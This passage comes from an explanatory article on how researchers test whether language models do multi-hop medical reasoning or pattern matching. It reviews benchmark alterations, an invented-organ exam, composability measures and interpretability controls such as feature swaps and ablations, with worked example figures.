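The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost 18, 23 and 25 questions, but the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how many. The printed confidence intervals are also odd, because their endpoints correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68. These problems matter little for the three larger losses, but DeepSeek-R1's loss is less certain. It is statistically significant on an exact test only if the model missed the altered version of every question it had originally missed.

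Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should score equally well on both. But the altered question also requires a new judgement. Suppose a model infers preeclampsia and rates the four treatments 9, 6, 2 and 1 out of 10. In the original question, it only has to pick the highest-rated one. Once that treatment is removed, it has to decide whether a 6 is good enough, and it could get this wrong despite making the right diagnosis.

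Conversely, a model that links the findings directly to magnesium sulphate, the standard drug for preventing seizures in severe preeclampsia, might correctly choose "none" because the drug is not among the options. So a model can pass this test by pattern matching or fail it despite using multi-hop reasoning.

The altered questions are probably harder as well. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) finds that in one group of fairly difficult exam questions, the description points towards a wrong option. For example, a patient's high potassium and creatinine suggest kidney failure, but the right answer is the effect of a drug. Removing the correct option can make a question harder in a similar way, because the most tempting option left is wrong. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, so we don't know how many marks a person would lose.

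### Removing all the options

No one seems to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models yet. The closest test of current models is *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which removed the answer options altogether. Twelve models answered 2,576 exam questions with and without the options, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without options, but its accuracy fell from about 90% to 66%, as calculated from the paper's figures.

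Part of the fall comes from guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4

With k = 0.509, this gives 63%, so lucky guesses could account for about 12 of the 31 points. The options can also help a model rule out wrong answers or recognise a term it would not have produced without them. Some exam questions are hard to answer without options because several answers would be reasonable.

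The models may also have reasoned less without the answer options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and 530 without them, counting both the prompt and the answer. Much of that difference must come from what the model wrote, because other models used far fewer tokens on the same questions with options.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested whether the models had seen the questions before. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The models reconstructed between 9% and 27% of the questions. Their accuracy on these questions was higher than on the rest, by 7.4 points when given the answer options and 14.5 points without them.

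The model was therefore more accurate on familiar questions, though easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Most correct answers were to questions the model could not reconstruct, so memorised questions probably don't explain most of the score. The model could still be pattern matching, because a model can apply a direct association learned from textbooks to a patient it has never read about.

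Researchers can reduce the problem of models memorising test questions by replacing the questions regularly. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues designed their MedEvalArena benchmark so that they can regenerate its questions (*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, to avoid testing memorised facts. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from it. The models produced 488 questions in English and translated them into French.

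Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing either textbook. They averaged 63.8%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Two physicians each answered a sample of 100 questions and scored 27%. They said they had mostly guessed, because the questions relied on invented terms and many asked only for facts.

The models could not have known those facts, so they must have used clues in the questions and options. To find out where the clues were, Griot and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the same questions in four ways.

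| What DeepSeek-V3 received | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Options only | 46.5% | 45.5% |

When the model saw only the answer options, it kept nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Writing out its reasoning made almost no difference. In some of its explanations, it invented facts about the organ or justified its choice by saying that specific answers are often right in exams.

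This is strong evidence that a model can do well on a medical exam without the knowledge the exam is supposed to test, but weaker evidence of pattern matching. In other explanations, DeepSeek-V3 treated an invented disease as an ordinary autoimmune disorder and drew a conclusion from what is true of real ones. If its answer depended on that conclusion, it was doing multi-hop reasoning, even though it could not know whether the conclusion was true of this organ.

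The physicians could have made the same inference but scored close to chance, so something else probably helped the models. One possibility is that the language models that wrote the questions phrased true statements differently from false ones, in ways that other language models detect and people don't. Griot and colleagues used two different models to write the questions, but that doesn't remove phrasing patterns the two share. The researchers consider such biases unlikely to explain the whole gap.

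Test writers could remove these clues by writing four equally plausible options and choosing the correct one at random, since they can decide what is true of an invented organ. A model that had not read the textbook should then score about 25%, however good it is at exams. Giving the model the textbook and asking questions that combine two facts from it would test multi-hop reasoning much more directly.

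### Asking for each step, then for both

A wrong answer to a two-step question may just mean that the model didn't know one of the steps. To measure whether it can combine them, researchers ask about each step separately and then ask the combined question. They count only the cases where the model got both separate steps right:

composability = cases with both steps and the combined answer right / cases with both steps right

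In an invented example, we describe 200 patients to a model. We ask which disease each patient has and which test confirms that disease. In a separate prompt, we ask which test would confirm what the patient has, and the model must answer immediately.

| Separate questions | Patients | Combined question right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 90 |
| At least one wrong | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

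The model's accuracy on the combined question is only 50%, but its composability is 90/120 = 75%. Many of its failures came from missing knowledge. For the 10 patients in the second row, the model named the right test without being able to answer both steps. It may have guessed or linked the findings directly to the test.

Some of the 90 correct answers may also be guesses. We can check by asking the combined question again without the patient's description. If the model still names the right test in 30 of those cases, we exclude them from both counts, and composability falls to (90 − 30)/(120 − 30) = 67%. This correction can only lower the score because it removes only cases the model got right. It may be too strict, since the model could have reasoned properly about some of those patients.

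Even the remaining 67% could come from direct associations, because medical texts often mention a disease's symptoms and its confirmatory test on the same page.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to rule out such shortcuts for general knowledge. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but many texts mention her together with that country, so a model could answer correctly without using the year. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose starting point (here, Johansson) and answer appeared in the same document. They also excluded answers that a model could guess without the name and answers where it wrote down the intermediate step.

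The researchers tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. GPT-4o combined the two facts in only 7.6% of the cases where it knew both, compared with 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. On a similar set of questions without these safeguards, the models' average score was about three times as high.

GPT-4o's composability was 84.5% when the intermediate was a country but 5.7% when it was a year. The overall score is low mainly because about 96% of the questions go through a year. A single average for "medical reasoning" could mislead in the same way, since a model might combine facts well when the intermediate is a common disease but badly when it is a rare one.

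Newer models did better in Redwood Research's two-hop tests, though those questions ruled out memorised answers less strictly.

The search for shared documents would be hard to apply to diagnosis, because almost every useful link between symptoms and a test appears in some textbook. Researchers could instead state an arbitrary link in the prompt, such as that patients with preeclampsia go to room 12 and patients with gallbladder disease go to room 7, then describe a patient and ask for the room number. The model could not have learned a link between high blood pressure in pregnancy and room 12 during training. Swapping the room numbers between prompts would show whether its answer followed the disease.

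### Scoring the diagnosis at each stage

An exam question usually gives all the findings at once, whereas a doctor gets them over time. In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 1,238 MedQA questions into stages, such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results, to produce 3,078 problems. For each problem, medical reviewers wrote or checked a list of the disorders a doctor should suspect at that point.

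The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's suggestions that are right) with recall (the share of the listed disorders that it names):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference lists preeclampsia and gallbladder disease and a model suggests preeclampsia, migraine and hepatitis, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4. The table gives results on the 305 test problems when models named only the suspected disorders.

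| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that even strong models do poorly when given little information, but the study has no scores from doctors for comparison. The scoring also gives no credit for answers that are more specific than the reference, such as "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" where the reference says "respiratory disorder". GPT-5.2's low score may therefore be partly due to how specifically it names diseases.

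The improvement at later stages is also hard to interpret, because the prompt included the correct suspicions from earlier stages. When new findings did not change the correct suspicions, a model could score well by repeating the earlier ones.

Choi and colleagues altered the most recent of these earlier suspicions in 75 cases to test how much models relied on them. o3-mini's score fell by at most 0.05, so it seems to have relied mostly on the findings. A version of Qwen2.5-32B that they had trained on their data fell to 0.15 when the earlier suspicion was too vague but still reached 0.63 when it was an unrelated disease. Its answers clearly depended on the suspicion when it was vague, but it could apparently disregard one that didn't fit the patient.

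In a more realistic test, each model received its own earlier suspicions instead of the correct ones. o3-mini's overall score fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and the model never recovered after a wrong suspicion. Choi and colleagues attribute this to errors that carry over from one stage to the next. However, o3-mini's score had already fallen by 0.52 at stage 1, where, as they describe the task, there is no earlier suspicion to get wrong. Something else about the test must have changed, so the drop is not good evidence about how o3-mini builds on its own conclusions.

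### What an internal study could add

When altering a question lowers accuracy, the model may have been matching patterns, but the new question may also be harder or have an unfamiliar format. Stable accuracy doesn't establish multi-hop reasoning either, because a model could have separate associations for pregnant women and for women who have just given birth, and so answer both versions of a question correctly without inferring preeclampsia.

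A model's answers can change while its accuracy stays about the same. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) removed the letters from the answer options in 91 questions about children's hormonal disorders. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's accuracy fell only from 35% to 33%, but it gave the same answer with and without the letters on only 48% of the questions. Researchers should therefore compare answers question by question.

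Interventions could settle some of these ambiguities. Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy fell the most in the table from Bedi and colleagues, has open weights, so researchers could run a swap test on it. They would give it the original version of a question and replace the patient's disease in both the model's activity and its written reasoning. If the answer changed to suit the new disease, and the original diagnosis also appeared in the model's processing of the altered version, the error on the altered version probably arose when the model had to reject the remaining options. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the answer format alone can cause errors in triage.

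Researchers could suppress an open model's features for autoimmune disease and see which of its answers about the invented organ change. If suppressing unrelated features had less effect, the changed answers would be the ones that relied on an analogy with real medicine.

Yang and colleagues copied Mistral 7B's activity at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into another prompt and checked whether the model then named the year. The method recovered countries more often than years, which fits the difference in accuracy between the two. Like a successful probe, though, it doesn't show that the model's final answer depended on the country or year.

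Examining a model's internals can't show whether an altered question is harder for everyone. Doctors would have to answer both versions to test that. If their scores also fell sharply when the correct option was removed, the harder question could explain much of the models' drop in accuracy.

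## Common errors in reading the evidence, and the controls that catch them

Before researchers intervene on a model, they choose which cases to trace, which dictionary of features to use, how to label the features and how strong to make the intervention. Any of these choices can make a chain of reasoning steps appear where the model has none, or hide one that exists.

### Choosing cases because their graphs look clear

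Lindsey and colleagues published only their successful graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so those graphs don't show how often the model reasons in two steps. Even if a model reasoned that way for only 10 patients out of 100, researchers could publish four accurate graphs that all show two steps.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini label 1,000 graphs of Gemma 2 2B completing sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 then scored how interesting each graph was, partly by whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept. The researchers used the scores to pick 10 graphs for review and presented two. Automated scoring is a sensible way to search many graphs for hypotheses, but it can't show how common hidden intermediates are, because nobody reviewed the other 990.

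The control is to fix the list of cases before tracing them and report every result. Patel and colleagues did this with 100 capital-city prompts like the one about Dallas. Their method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 prompts. In two of the other three, the features were present but the method missed them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

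*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a common method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are. A medical study could describe each patient in several ways and report how often the same diagnosis appears in the graph.

### Naming features after seeing the answer

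A researcher could label a feature that responds to passages about pregnancy, high blood pressure and swollen legs as either "high-risk pregnancy" or "preeclampsia", but only the second label makes the graph look like a reasoning chain that passes through the diagnosis. Someone who already knows the answer may choose that label without noticing the alternative. The small hand-labelled sample in the study by Tan and colleagues carries this risk.

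An automated labeller can make the same mistake. In the method of Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 mini receives the prompt when it describes a feature, and also the model's three most likely next words when it groups the features. Because Dallas is in Texas, a prompt that mentions Dallas could bias it towards a Texas group before it processes any descriptions, though the method instructs it to take group names only from the descriptions. Hiding the prompt and the predictions would show whether the method still finds the intermediate in 97 of 100 cases.

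The researchers also set each group of features they had found to zero, which made the correct capital less likely, and doubled it, which made the capital more likely. These results are stronger evidence that the group matters than that its name is accurate, because features that promote "Austin" directly would have the same effects. Replacing the group with one for another state would test whether the name is accurate.

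Patel and colleagues compared automated groups of features with human ones, using 15 graphs whose features people had already grouped. An LLM read a description of each group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups, 80.8% for automated groups of similar size and 22.1% for random groups.

The automated groups had an advantage in this test because GPT-5 mini had formed them from the same feature descriptions the test used. When the LLM matched groups to text passages instead, the human and automated groups scored almost the same (81.8% and 81.7%). An LLM also wrote the descriptions of the human groups, so the study compares ways of grouping features, not the names people gave the groups.

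Arora and colleagues compared descriptions of eight groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. A second model used each description to predict what activated the group or which next words it promoted. The scores are correlations between the predictions and the real values.

| What the description had to predict | Human expert | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
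| Which next words it promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The LLM had 20 attempts at each description, and only the best one counted. The averages also hide large differences, such as for the group that promotes "Austin", where the expert scored 0.665 on the first task and the LLM scored 0.437.

Automated labels seem good enough for a first look at questions about capital cities, but Patel and colleagues found them too coarse on arithmetic to capture the structure that earlier work had established. Neither comparison includes a diagnosis. For a medical study, it would be safer to have someone label the features from the passages that activate them, without seeing the patient's case or the answer.

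### Taking a sensible label for a sensible computation

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is easy to misread. On the Dallas prompt, it responds most strongly to the word "is". On five related prompts, it responds to "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital". The feature prepares the model to say "capital", which a researcher could not have known from the Dallas prompt alone.

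A correct label can also mislead. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Patel and colleagues found a feature that responds mainly to "capital" in the financial sense. A feature labelled "shock" in a medical graph might respond to the word in any sense, including when a patient says some news came as a shock. An arrow from that feature to "low blood pressure" would still look medically sound, even though the feature isn't specific to the medical condition.

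*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) cites a more extreme case. Researchers trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtained features with plausible automatic descriptions.

The control is to test the feature on texts that separate the possible meanings. For a feature labelled "preeclampsia", the texts could include these:

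| Text | If the feature detects the word | If it represents the patient's condition |
|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman with the typical findings, but no disease name | Inactive | Active |
| The same findings four days after delivery | Inactive | Active |
| A healthy woman whose sister had preeclampsia | Active | Weak or inactive |
| A woman in whom doctors have ruled out preeclampsia | Active | Weak or inactive |

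Birardi and Paulo expect near misses like the last two to reveal more than the prompts they used. A feature that passes all four tests probably represents the diagnosis.

### Treating a dictionary's features as the model's own units

The dictionary of an SAE or transcoder is the set of features it learns. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same model and data can produce different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to a feature in the other dictionary was at least 0.7. Gerasimov et al. and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) made similar comparisons with different matching rules.

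| Source | Features in each dictionary | Features with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

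SAEs with larger dictionaries generally share a smaller fraction of their features. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with the older ReLU activation function than between those with the newer TopK. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had accurate descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still be specific to one training run.

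The disagreement between runs is less damaging than it looks from the percentages. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared features that nearly always reappeared with features that almost never did. Removing the unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. As a group, the unstable features also covered similar regions of the model's activity in every run, but each run divided those regions differently, much as two textbooks might divide the hypertensive disorders of pregnancy into different chapters.

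A preeclampsia feature in one dictionary could therefore correspond to two or three features in another. Features for rare diseases may be especially unstable, because the unstable features in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones. But many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words, so the pattern may not apply to medical concepts.

How much a feature matters can also depend on the dictionary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word, because their expected effect is clear. They removed these features one at a time and measured the model's score for the word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE type and layer, this lowered the score significantly more than removing comparable random features did.

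Most effects were small. For nouns, the word's score fell by 0.063 on average, which would reduce the odds of the word by about 6% if the other scores stayed the same. "Causally necessary" therefore means the feature makes a measurable difference, not that the model needs it to produce the word.

The word stayed close to its original rank after 96–98% of removals with LlamaScope, one type of SAE, and after 62–71% with GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models. The underlying models also differ, but Cho and colleagues also compared 627 pairs of features for the same words in two types of SAE on the same Gemma models. Removing a feature disturbed later layers more with one type than with the other.

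Researchers can guard against this by repeating the main intervention with a second dictionary, preferably of a different type, or with the model's own neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting how stable features are across training runs, and *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method that makes features more stable. Agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove the result, because both may share the replacement-model errors that make a chain look like a direct link.

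### Using interventions so strong that any answer would change

Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B, using four kinds of two-hop question. In each swap, they suppressed the features for one entity, such as California, and amplified those for another. They first amplified features 20-fold, a standard setting for single features, and searched for a better strength when that failed. Most successful strengths were near 2.4 or 6.9. Weaker swaps could leave the old answer in place, and stronger ones sometimes disrupted the text.

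Removing a feature can also be too strong an intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures how much a removal changes a model's activity and finds that setting a component to zero can push that activity outside its normal range.

Birardi and Paulo also changed random features to test whether the content of a swap matters. They used the same number of features from the same layers, and excluded any feature that belonged to a relevant concept.

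| Question | Pairs tested | Labelled features produced the intended answer | Random features did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Another control used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels. On the capitals, it succeeded in only 4.2% of pairs, so influence alone does not explain the result.

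In three of the four sets, however, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. A researcher who checked only whether "Austin" had disappeared would have judged the random features more effective. Similarly, if a medical model stops asking about vision after an intervention on preeclampsia, that change alone does not show that the intervention acted specifically on preeclampsia. The concept-centre study had a related problem, since much of the apparent benefit in one Gemma model came from the harm done by the random directions used for comparison.

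For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of features at various strengths and counted the best result, so the 72.8% doesn't measure how often Gemma reasons in two steps. They ran the same kind of search with random features, so the comparison is fair, but a single planned swap would succeed less often. Some combinations also included features for the new answer itself. If researchers turn on features for Sacramento and the model outputs "Sacramento", they learn nothing about whether California was an intermediate step, so a test of a chain should change only the features for the intermediate.

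Milder interventions can be more informative than stronger ones. When Arora and colleagues set a group of "Dallas Texas" neurons in Llama to zero, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%. This suggests that the answer depends partly on those neurons. A stronger intervention could have made the dependence look complete.

### When two routes hide each other

A model can also have two routes to an answer, each sufficient by itself. Suppose one route leads directly from the findings to a question about vision, the other passes through preeclampsia, and the answer depends only on the stronger signal.

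| What researchers silence | Direct signal | Signal through preeclampsia | Stronger signal | Model's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | Vision |
| The direct route | 0 | 1 | 1 | Vision |
| The preeclampsia route | 1 | 0 | 1 | Vision |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Something else |

If two routes each produce a signal of 1 and the model uses only the stronger signal, silencing either route alone changes nothing, so both appear unused. Measuring the answer's probability wouldn't help, because the stronger signal stays at 1. If the model added the signals instead, silencing one route would reduce the total from 2 to 1, and the change in probability would show the effect.

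A backup may also become active only when another component fails, as in the GPT-2 Small example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that had been proposed as an explanation for this compensation.

The control is to silence components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this to find backups in GPT-2 Small. Adding these backups to the known circuit roughly halved the difference between how the circuit and the full model responded to the same removals, from 0.47 to 0.24.

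Researchers can also remove a whole circuit and search for a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, and found no compact backup. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

Arora and colleagues found that silencing most groups of neurons in Llama one at a time barely changed the answer, but this does not show that those groups did nothing.

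### A test with invented numbers

Suppose researchers choose 200 patient descriptions in advance. For each patient, doctors name the most likely disease and an alternative, and write two follow-up questions, each suited to only one of the diseases. The model must choose a question immediately, without naming a disease. The researchers choose the features and the strength using separate patients, then keep them fixed.

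For each of the 200 patients, researchers replace the model's diagnosis with the alternative. As a control, they separately change the same number of random features in the same layers by the same amount. A change counts as a success only if the model then outputs the question associated with the alternative disease. The swap succeeds for 120 patients and the random change for 14.

- Swap: 120/200 = 60%, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/200) = 3.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%
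- Random change: 14/200 = 7%, with a standard error of √(0.07 × 0.93/200) = 1.8 points and an interval of about 3% to 11%

The difference is 53 points. Both changes were tested on the same patients, so the uncertainty in this difference depends on how many patients succeeded under both. The interval is about 46 to 60 points if all 14 patients who succeeded under the random change also succeeded under the swap, and 44 to 62 if none did. In either case, disturbance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

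These intervals treat the patients as independent. If the 200 patients represent only 20 diseases, with ten patients each, a swap that works for one patient will probably work for others with the same disease. With a correlation of 0.3 between such patients, the sample is equivalent to only 200/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54 independent patients, and the interval for the swap widens to about 47% to 73%.

To test whether the model needed the original diagnosis, the researchers also silence the features that represent it, without replacing them. As a control, they check that silencing matched random features usually leaves the answer unchanged. Together, the two results give four patterns.

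| Original question after silencing the diagnosis | Question after the swap | Invented number of patients | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Follows the new diagnosis | 90 | A chain |
| Remains | Follows the new diagnosis | 30 | Both a chain and a direct association |
| Remains | Does not follow | 50 | A direct association |
| Disappears | Does not follow | 30 | Neither; the intervention may have damaged the processing or changed the wrong features |

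The third pattern needs another check, because a swap also fails if the chosen features don't represent the diagnosis. Researchers can repeat the swap while prompting the model to name the disease. If the model names the alternative diagnosis but still produces the original follow-up question, that question probably came from a direct association. If neither output changes, the swap was probably ineffective.

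A strong direct route could also hide a working chain in these 50 patients. If the researchers can find the direct route, silencing it and repeating the swap would reveal any such chain. The table is more reliable for the group than for any one patient, since random changes produced the "right" question 14 times.

### What the test would leave open

The swap tests only the second hop, so a model that inferred preeclampsia from the word "pregnant" alone could still pass.

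The result might not hold for a larger model, which may rely more or less on intermediate diagnoses. The larger dictionaries that researchers use to study larger models also tend to differ more from run to run. Success can vary widely even within one small model. Birardi and Paulo used the same method for all four of their question sets, and it worked for 77.8% of the book pairs but 18.9% of the painting pairs. A success rate for disorders of pregnancy might likewise fail to predict the rate for heart disease.

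The test would be harder to run on real patients. A woman can have both preeclampsia and gallstones, her record may omit her blood pressure, and doctors may disagree about what to ask her next. The test needs two diseases that call for clearly different questions, so it excludes many such patients. If doctors could write suitable questions for only 200 of 1,000 hospital records, the 60% figure would apply to those 200, and the model might handle the other 800 differently.
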